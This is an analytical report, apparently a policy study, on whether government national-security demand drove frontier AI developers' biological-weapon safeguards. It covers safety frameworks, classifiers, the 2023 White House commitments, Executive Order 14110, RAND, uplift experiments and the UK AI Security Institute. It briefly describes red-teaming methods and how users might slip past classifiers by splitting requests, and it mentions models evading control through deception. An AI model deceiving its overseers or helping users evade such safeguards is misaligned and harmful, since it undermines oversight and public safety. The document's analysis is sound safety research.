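# Government national-security demand and AI developers' investment in biological safeguards

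## How government demand could shape AI developers' biological safeguards

Biological safeguards are measures AI developers use to try to keep their models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The leading developers guard more heavily against this danger than against most other kinds of misuse. Since 2023, governments have also pressed them to address it by executive order, through testing agreements, and through requests from defence and biosecurity agencies. It is unclear how much this pressure explains the developers' efforts. This matters because safeguards that a company built to satisfy officials may not last if those officials lose interest.

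The companies discussed here are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of their products are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then converse about nearly any subject, including virology. Security agencies group the weapons that such a model might help with as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN). *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the concern that AI could lower the barriers to creating known biological threats or even new ones.

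To limit biological misuse, developers can filter dangerous material, such as detailed protocols for engineering pathogens, out of a model's training text and train the model to refuse certain requests. They can also run a classifier, a separate model that reads requests and answers and blocks those in a forbidden category. A patient user may get around a classifier by splitting a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions, so developers also monitor accounts for patterns over time. Under trusted access, vetted users get a version of the model with fewer restrictions. Sellers of made-to-order DNA and RNA add a safeguard outside the model by checking their orders and customers, a practice called synthesis screening. These measures differ in maturity. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), the frameworks of all the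 Forum's member firms named refusal training and automated monitoring of requests and answers, only some named purpose-built classifiers, and identity checks on users were still experimental.

Safety frameworks are published policies in which a developer says which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. The first dates from September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. For biology, the trigger is usually some degree of uplift, meaning how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI model than with other available tools, typically the internet. The baseline varies by company. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative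 AI. Anthropic's framework sets a threshold at models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

### Biology's place in the frameworks

Every safety framework released by frontier developers mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), which drew on the frameworks METR had collected by July 2025. Anthropic called this striking and "not necessarily intuitive". Language models are generalists, unlike the specialised models that predict protein structures, and a company worried about security could have started with many other threats.

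This pattern does not hold for every developer. In METR's comparison from a few months later, eleven of the twelve frameworks treat biological weapons as a threat to plan for. The exception is the framework from Cohere, which sells to businesses and concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code. Several large developers have no framework. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urged four of the nine companies it graded (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) to publish one.

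A risk's inclusion in a framework does not mean that developers rank it highly. Cyberattacks appear in METR's table almost as often as biological weapons do, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that most frameworks concentrate on CBRN, cyber and autonomous behaviour. Biology stands out for the severity that developers attach to it and the protections they have activated. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) found that leading developers' frameworks almost universally put help with CBRN weapons in the highest tier of risk. When Anthropic first activated its stricter tier of protections in 2025, it aimed the deployment measures narrowly at CBRN weapons, with biological weapons a major initial focus, and had no equivalent measures for cyberattacks in that tier.

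Developers' motives are hard to infer from their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework a zero on how well it justified its exclusions, because it covers biological weapons but omits chemical, nuclear and radiological ones without saying why.

### What can stand in for a budget

Developers do not publish what they spend on safeguards by type of danger. Outside assessors have not supplied these figures either, and none of the 37 indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index is a spending figure. Anyone tracking changes in investment therefore has to rely on indirect measures.

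The closest available figure for the cost of biological safeguards comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that classifiers that block bioweapon-related output account for close to 5% of the total cost of inference (running a model to answer users) for some models. That is a substantial sum at Anthropic's scale, and it recurs with every answer. But the figure covers one safeguard at one company, and Amodei gave no matching figure for cyber safeguards, so it cannot show that biological safeguards cost more than those for other dangers.

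Tests are easier to count, and the Future of Life Institute's index records which companies test for dangerous capabilities, run uplift trials with human participants and pay outsiders to find weaknesses. But a count does not show differences in quality. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* concluded that biological evaluations are difficult to compare across companies because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, and that outsiders see little of how companies monitor and respond to what they find.

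Staffing is even harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which could show when either company began advertising for biologists, though a posting shows only an intention to hire. Most other estimates cover safety as a whole and don't separate out biology. For example, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. *How much of AI labs research is safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to sort company publications by title into safety, capabilities and other.

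Two further signs are restrictions on access to a model's biological abilities and filters that turn away legitimate scientists, since both lose the developer some business. The Frontier Model Forum warned that automated filters may produce a high rate of such false positives. Refusals are in one respect a better measure than spending, because a company that inconveniences paying biologists more readily than paying programmers shows that biological safety is a priority. Using refusals this way would require comparable figures.

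### Three explanations

One explanation is that officials asked for work on biology and developers complied. Governments had reason to ask about biology before other dangers, because biological weapons are a familiar category, with treaties against them and agencies whose job is to prevent their use. Officials can therefore easily recognise work on biological safeguards as responsible conduct, and check it. A defence official can understand what it means for a model to refuse to help with a pathogen, but would find it much harder to judge whether a company has made progress against a model that deceives its own developers. Half of the frameworks in METR's comparison use the security agencies' grouping, CBRN, but this is weak evidence of official influence, since a company that feared engineered pandemics for its own reasons would probably have used the customary term as well.

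Another explanation is that developers put biology first because they assessed it as the gravest risk, judging the likelihood and severity of harm from the evidence available at the time. Anthropic argues that an attack with a virus could spread far beyond its first target. It adds that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and accessible laboratory equipment have weakened the material obstacles that used to protect the public, so know-how is now a larger share of what stands in an attacker's way. Amodei says he ranks cyberattacks lower, even though AI-led ones have already happened, because they are much less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up. Fortune (2026) noted when the essay appeared that he had warned about AI and bioweapons for years.

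These are real arguments, and they would support the same ranking if no government had ever asked. But they are limited evidence of a company's motives, because a company that had acted to please officials would offer them too. Anthropic described the scenarios as low-probability and high-impact, and said its staff debated how large the risk was and whether anyone could meaningfully estimate it.

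The remaining possibility is that companies and governments listened to the same people. Biosecurity specialists advise agencies, write for think tanks and consult for developers, and developers in turn brief officials. The references on biological weapons in METR's comparison show some of this overlap. They include three documents from January 2024: a study by RAND, a think tank that does much of its work for the US government; a paper from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up; and an experiment by OpenAI, co-written by the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande. If a small group of specialists persuaded both sides, official demand and company priorities would rise together without either causing the other. The group might have been right about the danger, so this explanation is partly compatible with the one based on assessed risk, but the two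 differ over whose assessment counted.

All three leave room for a more modest role for governments, in which their demand raises or sustains spending without setting developers' priorities. If a developer already ranks biology first and a government begins testing its models for several dangers, the developer may hire more people to work on each while biology stays first. Government support would matter a great deal in a situation Amodei describes. He writes that nothing requires companies to keep their classifiers, and he fears a prisoner's dilemma in which each can cut its costs by dropping them while the public bears the added risk. Even a company that considers biology the worst danger could drop its classifiers to compete with a cheaper rival. Government demand would then keep the classifiers in place, though it played no part in the original decision to adopt them.

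### How official demand could reach a budget

The threat of regulation is the most familiar channel. A company that expects a law may install safeguards early, either to show that the law is unnecessary or to influence what it requires. The threat is credible for biology. Raj Panjabi argued in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026) that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis. Developers do not always resist regulation. Amodei, for example, wrote that the time for targeted legislation on bioweapons might be approaching.

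Governments also hold information that companies lack. Anthropic acknowledged that governments know more about the plans and intentions of would-be attackers, and said it had benefited from letting two government bodies test its models voluntarily: Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and, in the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Sharing such information makes it hard to separate government demand from the company's own assessment of risk. An official who shares secret intelligence about a weapons programme is in effect making a request, but is also giving the company more reason to fear an attack. If the company then spends more on safeguards, both the request and the intelligence are partly responsible, and outsiders who cannot see the intelligence cannot tell how much each contributed.

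A government department that buys AI services can make safeguards a condition of the contract, but it can also ask for fewer limits. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and forfeited the contract.

Control over model releases gives the government more influence, since it affects all of a company's customers at once. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 within days of its public release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. A developer that has received such an order has reason to build the safeguards officials are likely to look for next time.

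Reputation is the least visible channel. A company that officials consider responsible may get earlier warning of new rules and a more sympathetic hearing when something goes wrong. Legibility to officials matters most in this channel because the reward depends on what they notice. A developer that cared only about its standing would spend money on safeguards against the dangers officials understand best, even if other dangers were worse.

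### Five tests of the explanations

Several events since 2023 could help distinguish between the explanations, from that year's US Executive Order 14110 on AI to the US government's turn towards cyber risk in 2026. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Test | Officials asked and developers complied | Developers judged biology the gravest danger | The same people persuaded both |
|---|---|---|---|
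| Which came first | The official request precedes the safeguard | Company tests and policies precede the request | Both appear at about the same time, with the same names behind them |
| Official demand falls | Safeguards lapse or stop growing | Safeguards keep pace with what models can do | Safeguards last while those people keep their influence inside companies |
| Demand moves to another danger | Effort follows, and biology loses ground | Effort moves only if the evidence of danger has changed | Companies and officials move together, after the same warnings |
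| Demand covers several dangers equally | Safeguards even out across them | Biology stays ahead | Official lists resemble the developers' own, and biology stays ahead |
| Match with the threats that agencies name | Safeguards follow the agencies' list | Safeguards follow the developer's own scenarios, even where agencies name others | Both sides use the same scenarios and overlook the same things |

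Timing is easy to misread as evidence of whether government demand led companies to invest in biological safeguards. A company may act before any request because it expects one, and officials often tell companies what they want in private before saying so publicly. The events were also close together, since Amodei dates Anthropic's first public discussion of biological risk to 2023, the year official demand took shape.

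A fall in government demand would reveal more about why developers maintain safeguards. Some safeguards would survive through inertia, since a company gains little by deleting a test it has already written. But classifiers cost money every day, so a developer that keeps paying for them after demand falls has some reason other than current demand, though it could be an expectation that demand will return.

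When government demand shifts from biology to another danger, that danger may have grown at the same time. If models suddenly become much better at breaking into computers, a developer that shifts effort to cyber may be responding to officials or to its own test results. Changes in its biological safeguards can help distinguish the two. We would expect those safeguards to weaken if the developer is following government demand, but a higher assessed cyber risk gives it no reason to weaken them.

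Laws that list several dangers together give biology no priority, at least on paper. If developers' biological safeguards stay ahead of their other safeguards under such a law, that is evidence that developers are not simply complying with it. But it only counts as evidence after some time has passed, because developers that began with biology have a head start there. Regulators may also enforce the law less evenly than it is written.

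Besides comparing dates, one can check whether developers' safeguards cover the threats that agencies name. Agencies name four kinds of weapon: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A developer working from their list would probably cover all four. OpenAI's framework sets capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, but leaves nuclear and radiological ones in a secondary group of dangers for further research. Anthropic's covers all four but, as noted, began in practice with biology. Both choices suggest some independent judgement about where a language model would help an attacker most. This evidence is not conclusive, because the agencies' most detailed accounts of the threat are secret, and a developer that followed them closely might appear from outside to be using its own judgement.

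## The 2023 White House commitments and executive order

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public language model, in March 2023. Before the release, outside specialists red-teamed it, attacking it as a hostile user would to see whether it would help someone build a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI described those tests later that year in an update for the UK AI Safety Summit. By March, Anthropic had started similar work and had approached Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy that began working with developers in February. The White House did not announce its first commitments from AI developers until July.

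In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) explained his team's method to senators. The team wrote several dozen questions about the gaps in knowledge that a would-be attacker would have to fill to build a working weapon. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, they asked each question at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented facts, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time. The team also ran more than a dozen questions 10,000 times on versions that simulated models from several months or a year before, which did significantly worse. Casagrande concluded that the same study a year earlier would probably have found a low risk, and that a year later models capable of real help might already be available.

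Anthropic reached a similar conclusion in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). Over six months, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing a version of its model without the monitoring used on the public product. The company judged that its models' help to an attacker was probably small but growing fairly fast, and that the risk could become real within two to three years. By the time it published these findings on 26 July, it had changed its training to reduce harmful answers and added classifiers to its public model.

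Gryphon also held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity specialists to decide which kinds of misuse Anthropic should train its models to refuse. Their list went well beyond weapons that kill people, to include collapsing an ecosystem, crippling the biotechnology economy and reconstructing details that scientists had removed from sensitive papers. The White House did not include these among the dangers it listed later that year, which is some evidence that Anthropic was following its advisers' judgement rather than an official list.

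### The briefing, the commitments and the testimony

In April 2023 Casagrande carried a small black box into a White House briefing. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that it held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if assembled correctly, and that a chatbot had given him the recipe. New York Times reporter Gabriel Dance adds in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had prepared the tubes with instructions from ChatGPT, and that a colleague took them to the meeting. Bloomberg's podcast *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* dates the visit to April and credits it with alerting officials to the danger.

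The demonstration showed that a chatbot could supply an accurate plan and a shopping list, but not that a novice could carry the plan out, because the ingredients were unassembled and the person following the chatbot's advice was a professional genetic engineer. It still matters for the chronology, because Casagrande's firm had been working with developers for about two months when officials saw the box. None of these accounts suggests that Anthropic sent him. But one of the people who persuaded the White House to worry was a specialist whose firm Anthropic had hired, as we would expect if the same people persuaded both the government and the developers.

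On 21 July, seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary promises at the White House. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out these promises, which applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market. The companies promised to red-team major new models, using their own staff and outsiders, and to give "significant attention" to five subjects. Biological, chemical and radiological risks came first, followed by cyber capabilities, tool use, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. The list omitted nuclear weapons. A September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), weakened the promise slightly by adding that companies would attend to these subjects "where relevant" to what a model could do and how people would use it.

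These commitments named subjects for testing but set no standard for the tests and required no particular safeguard. Officials also did not impose them on unwilling companies. Anthropic, for example, wrote that it was pleased to "advocate for" the commitments as well as join them.

Four days later, Amodei (2023) took the warning to a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*. He said that bias and misinformation were already present, and that losing control of autonomous systems was a more distant risk. He put the misuse of science for large-scale destruction, above all in biology, two to three years away. He wrote that current models could fill in some of the harder steps towards a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably, and that a simple extrapolation suggested a substantial risk that later models would fill in all of them. Anthropic had already briefed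 US officials, who found its results disquieting. Amodei asked for mandatory safety tests that gave top priority to national-security misuse because it was both imminent and severe. Senators from both parties expressed alarm, according to TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023).

The testimony also suggests that Anthropic thought about which dangers officials could easily grasp. Amodei said long-term risks were hard to approach through policy because they were abstract and distant, and he proposed tackling them indirectly through nearer dangers that would "serve as practice". The next day Anthropic described national security as an area that governments are "naturally familiar with" and where they could collaborate with developers. These remarks are about how to work with governments and don't explain why the company went to Gryphon in the first place. But Anthropic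 also called biology a "test project" for a method it meant to use on other dangers, and it might well have picked a test project that officials would understand.

### What Executive Order 14110 asked for

President Biden signed the order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Its central term is "dual-use foundation model", which means a model that is trained on broad data, works in many contexts and has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model must also perform very well, or be easy to modify so that it does, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons, enabling powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control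 through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses, so better biological safeguards would not have exempted a company.

Under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, developers of these models had to tell the government about their training plans, their security and the results of their red-team tests. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects, which closely match two earlier lists.

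| List | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of GPT-4 before its release, as OpenAI described them | CBRN weapons | Cyber risk | Tool use | Self-replication |
| July commitments, White House | Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Cyber capabilities | Tool use and control of physical systems | Self-replication |
| Interim reporting under the order, White House | Biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors | Software vulnerabilities and exploits | Use of tools to influence real or virtual events | Self-replication or propagation |

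The resemblance is too close to be a coincidence. Officials probably carried the July list into the order, and the July list may have come from tests that developers were already running. However, OpenAI wrote its description after signing the commitments and could have arranged it to match them. One significant difference between the lists is that the order's interim reporting rule keeps only biological weapons from the four CBRN categories.

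The interim rule required frontier developers to report any biological tests they had run and any protections they had added, but it did not require them to run such tests or to install a classifier.

The order also set two reporting thresholds, based on how much computing a developer used to train a model. The general threshold was 10^26 operations. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

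EvolutionaryScale reported using just over 10^24 operations to train ESM3, a protein model with 98 billion parameters that it announced in June 2024. That is about ten times the biological threshold of 10^23 operations and a hundredth of the general threshold of 10^26. If the general threshold had been the only one, the company would not have had to report ESM3.

The order does not give a reason for the gap between the two thresholds. Its drafters may have judged that a given amount of computing is more dangerous when a developer spends it on genomes and proteins than on web pages. They may also have noticed that biological models are small and that a single threshold would miss all of them. The lower threshold applied to specialist laboratories. Chatbots such as GPT-4 and Claude learn mostly from text and code, so only the higher threshold applied to them. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training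 at around 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of that threshold. Companies also had to report training that they were planning, so the order did apply to the frontier developers. But the lower threshold, its most distinctively biological rule, hardly affected them and cannot explain their safeguards.

Section 4.4 gave federal agencies tasks on CBRN threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had 180 days to assess how AI could help people make such weapons and to recommend ways to oversee the models. The Department of Defense had 120 days to commission a study from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine on how AI could raise or reduce biological risks, including risks from training models on the government's own pathogen data. The section also set out a framework for DNA screening. The preceding section covered cyberattacks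 and critical infrastructure at similar length.

### What Homeland Security found and asked for

The DHS office for countering weapons of mass destruction finished its 24-page report in late April 2024, and the department released it on 21 June, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The report warned that public AI tools could make it easier to learn how to develop and deliver chemical and biological weapons, as Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) recounts. Attackers would still need a laboratory, but they might get around that by using "cloud labs", which run experiments for remote customers. The office also blamed the risk on gaps in existing US rules on biological and chemical security. Axios' *DHS* (2024) noted the report's finding that some current chemical and biological models had high failure rates and produced made-up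 information.

DHS asked developers to protect their model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft and to apply stricter standards for access to specialised tools, such as those that design proteins. It also proposed a common framework under which third parties would test models before release and developers would report hazards afterwards. FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* also lists customer checks for high-risk tools, limits on the sensitive biological data available for training, and government-written test questions with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". Nextgov pointed out that none of these recommendations was enforceable. President Trump revoked the executive order on the first day of his second term, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* notes.

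By then developers were already doing some of what DHS wanted. According to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, the report noted that they had internal evaluations and red teams, though their approaches varied. Mary Ellen Callahan, who ran the office, told FedScoop that the frontier developers all wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job". On her account, the companies already accepted that biology mattered but needed a standard to follow, and perhaps access to knowledge that only the government had.

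Callahan told Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat* why her office concentrated on chemical and biological threats when the president had also asked about nuclear and radiological ones. She gave three reasons: AI had advanced further in chemistry and biology, some models already contained relevant formulas, and the Department of Energy was preparing a separate classified report on the other two threats. She agreed that this was a judgement about which danger would arrive soonest, not which was worst. Her first reason resembles the one Amodei had given the Senate, while her last reflects a division of labour between departments rather than the size of the risk. She added that the deeper review had left her less worried, partly because physically making a weapon remained hard.

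### Who wrote the demand

Some critics believed that the order reflected the views of a small network close to the AI companies. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published by Politico shortly before Biden signed, described that network. The network's main funder was Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI, and another $10 million in May for biosecurity. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, could decide how to spend both grants. He had overseen technology and national-security policy in the Biden White House, and in September 2023 he joined the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. In April a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott,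 circulated a proposal for licensing advanced AI and claimed to have shared it with about 40 congressional staff.

In December 2023 Politico reported on RAND's part in the order. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, drew on that report in a Senate Commerce Committee (2024) letter to Matheny. According to the letter, Matheny had openly acknowledged that RAND helped the White House draft the order. Politico had also found that RAND staff supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting rules and the CBRN tasks. Cruz added that the order adopted all six recommendations Alstott had made to the Senate in September 2023. He accused RAND of serving large AI companies and helping the administration control speech, and he asked for RAND's records.

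RAND described a smaller role. By Cruz's own summary, its spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports that he described RAND's role as researching critical topics and then sharing the results. He had earlier told Politico that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing RAND's analysis, and that Matheny had no financial interest in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also denied that money motivated it or the groups it funds.

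RAND's involvement is therefore documented, and the dispute is over how much it wrote. The grants, Matheny's seat on the trust and Alstott's proposal are also on record. The claim that Open Philanthropy's money shaped RAND's recommendations is an inference, and Cruz's letter provides no document to show it. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* similarly conceded that officials' ties to another think tank in the same network did not prove that the think tank or its donors dictated the officials' opinions.

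The claim that RAND put biology at the top of the executive order is also only an inference. The July commitments had already listed biological risks first, and outside testers had examined GPT-4 before Open Philanthropy made either grant. RAND's drafts might explain why biology takes up so much of section 4, but not why developers were already testing for it. Influence through older ties is harder to rule out, since in 2017 Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million for AI safety work.

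### What the evidence showed at the time

When Biden signed the order, no one had published a controlled experiment on whether chatbots helped would-be attackers. Concern was based on red-teaming, which shows what information a model can provide but not whether a person could have found it online anyway. Casagrande acknowledged to senators in December 2023 that no sufficiently large comparison yet existed.

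The best-known experiment of the period came from RAND, working with Gryphon. Small teams with similar training planned a biological attack on paper. Some could use a language model, and others had only the internet. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) presented the final results in January 2024 and reported no significant difference between the two sets of plans. RAND wrote in its summary that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. The month before, Casagrande had given senators a more alarming preliminary result, that teams with a model planned the operational side of an attack significantly better, though not the science. He had warned that the experiment used few teams.

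OpenAI published its own experiment days after RAND's. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course, and randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive. Some readers took this to mean that GPT-4 had no effect. A LessWrong post describing the study's design was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*, a stronger claim than OpenAI had made.

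Neither experiment could settle the question. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, noted that RAND had only 15 groups and argued that readers should treat both studies as guides for future research. With so few groups, RAND could have detected only a large effect from using a model. The RAND team wanted to test more models with more researchers, according to *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

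A separate objection was that planning on paper was the wrong thing to measure. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who had interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes, told Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) that each stage of making a weapon needs different, highly trained specialists, and that much of their knowledge is tacit. They learn it by handling fragile organisms in a laboratory, and a chatbot cannot pass it on in text. If she was right, a novice could have a model that answered every question on Gryphon's list and still be unable to make a weapon. Casagrande replied that the models were developing extremely fast and were already much better at science than he had expected. His reply did not address laboratory skill, although his own tests had found that models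 could help solve common problems with difficult laboratory procedures, which is part of what an experienced colleague would do.

These results are for 2023 models, which are far weaker than today's. Later tests moved toward Anthropic's forecast. Anthropic's *Strategic Warning for AI Risk* (March 2025) reported that its newest model gave novices some uplift, although even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Researchers later studied tacit knowledge too. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study in which people carried out a complex procedure at the bench.

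In 2023, companies and officials were both acting on a forecast that AI would pose a biological danger. The forecast was reasonable given how quickly the models were improving, but no one could have shown at the time that it was correct. Officials had no better public evidence than the companies did, and much of what they had came from people who worked with the companies. The lack of proof is therefore only a weak reason to think that companies chose biology to please officials.

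### Which came first

OpenAI and Anthropic had both begun their tests by March 2023, four months before the commitments. Anthropic had its first biological safeguards in place within days of the commitments, but they resulted from six months of testing that was nearly finished when it signed. A private request, or the expectation of one, may still have prompted the tests, but Anthropic and Casagrande describe the company approaching Gryphon and then briefing officials on the results. This evidence covers only two of the seven companies that signed in July, and the others may have started work on biology because of the commitments.

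Government demand did extend work on biological safeguards in at least one case. OpenAI wrote that it tested its image generator, DALL-E 3, for visual information that could help someone make or spread CBRN weapons, and that it did so "within the scope of our voluntary commitments". An image generator is unlikely to help anyone with a pathogen, so OpenAI might not have run the test without its promise to the White House.

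The dates are evidence against the idea that Anthropic and OpenAI acted because officials asked them to. They do not show whether the companies judged the danger for themselves or adopted the view of specialists who were also advising the government. One such specialist, Casagrande, tested Anthropic's models, briefed the White House and worked on RAND's experiment in the same year.

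## What the British and American safety institutes chose to test

In the days after President Biden signed his executive order, Britain and the United States each announced a safety institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institutes are now called AISI and CAISI, respectively. Neither can force a company to change a model, but both test unreleased models, and a company preparing for these tests learns which dangers its government cares about. If government demand explains why developers put biology first, biology should also stand out among the subjects the institutes chose to test.

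### Britain's early lists

AI developers helped to bring about AISI, one of the bodies that now make requests of them. According to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute originated in a 2023 meeting at Downing Street between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled them warning that AI was improving ever faster and that this would matter greatly for employment, security and the work of the state. That warning is too general to explain an interest in biology.

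The institute's forerunner, the Frontier AI Taskforce, was more specific in September 2023 about how risks could grow. It said, for example, that a model better at writing software could increase cyber threats, and one better at modelling biology could worsen biological threats. It wanted a neutral party to run the tests, so that companies would not be "marking their own homework", and it appointed an advisory board of AI researchers and national-security experts. By the end of October its chair had signed up 11 partner organisations with expertise in biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by models (Hogarth, 2023).

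The founding remit was much broader. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for early tests. The first was "dual-use capabilities", which covered cybercrime, biology and chemistry, persuasion, large-scale disinformation and the acquisition of weapons. The others were harm to society (such as bias and loss of privacy), the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control. The paper's introduction gave disinformation, cyberattacks and chemical weapons as examples of misuse, but did not mention biological weapons.

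Three months later, Hogarth (2024) gave a shorter list in *AI Safety Institute*. He wrote that work on misuse would concentrate on chemical and biological capabilities and on offensive cyber capabilities, because each could cause significant large-scale harm if left unchecked. He did not say who had made that assessment or how persuasion and disinformation had compared. The institute kept its work on societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards.

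Hogarth's reason is severity, as Amodei's was when he spoke to the Senate. The founding paper suggests another reason, because it justified a state-run institute partly by saying that only governments can run national-security tests, which require very sensitive knowledge. An institute set up partly for that reason would naturally start with weapons and cyberattacks, where the state knows things that companies don't, and would have less to add on biased answers. This explanation is close to the idea that officials favour dangers they can easily recognise and check, but it applies to cyberattacks as well as to biology.

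The institute also hired from the companies it would test. Its research director, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, later its chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Such hires could bring a company's priorities into government. But they are weak evidence that the companies influenced the institute's biological testing, because Irving was known for his work on keeping very capable AI systems under control.

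AISI's Chem-Bio team tests what models know and how well they can help in a laboratory. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in chemistry and one in biology, which the team wrote on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. The team compared models' answers with those of people with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. Other tests ask a model to write a laboratory protocol, or to work out from a photograph why an experiment has failed. According to the AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), the team sends its findings directly to leading AI companies, British officials and allied governments. It built that paper's test with SecureBio, a nonprofit co-founded by Kevin Esvelt,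 who had prepared the test tubes for the White House briefing in 2023, so the small group of specialists who advised both developers and officials that year was evidently still doing so three years later.

### From Safety to Security

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would set up a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work with the defence ministry's science laboratory. Kyle (2025) gave the same examples to a parliamentary committee ten days later.

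Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and Hogarth said it had focused on security from the start. But UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, thought the government was shifting away from safety towards national security. Kyle's claim gets some support from the institute's trends report at the end of that year, which still covered persuasion, emotional reliance on chatbots and the ability of models to copy themselves.

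The new name made little difference for biology, which Hogarth had already identified as one of two misuse priorities a year before. The government removed a competing subject, bias, and added fraud and child sexual abuse. The announcement gave developers no new reason to favour biological safeguards over cyber ones.

### How Washington divided the work

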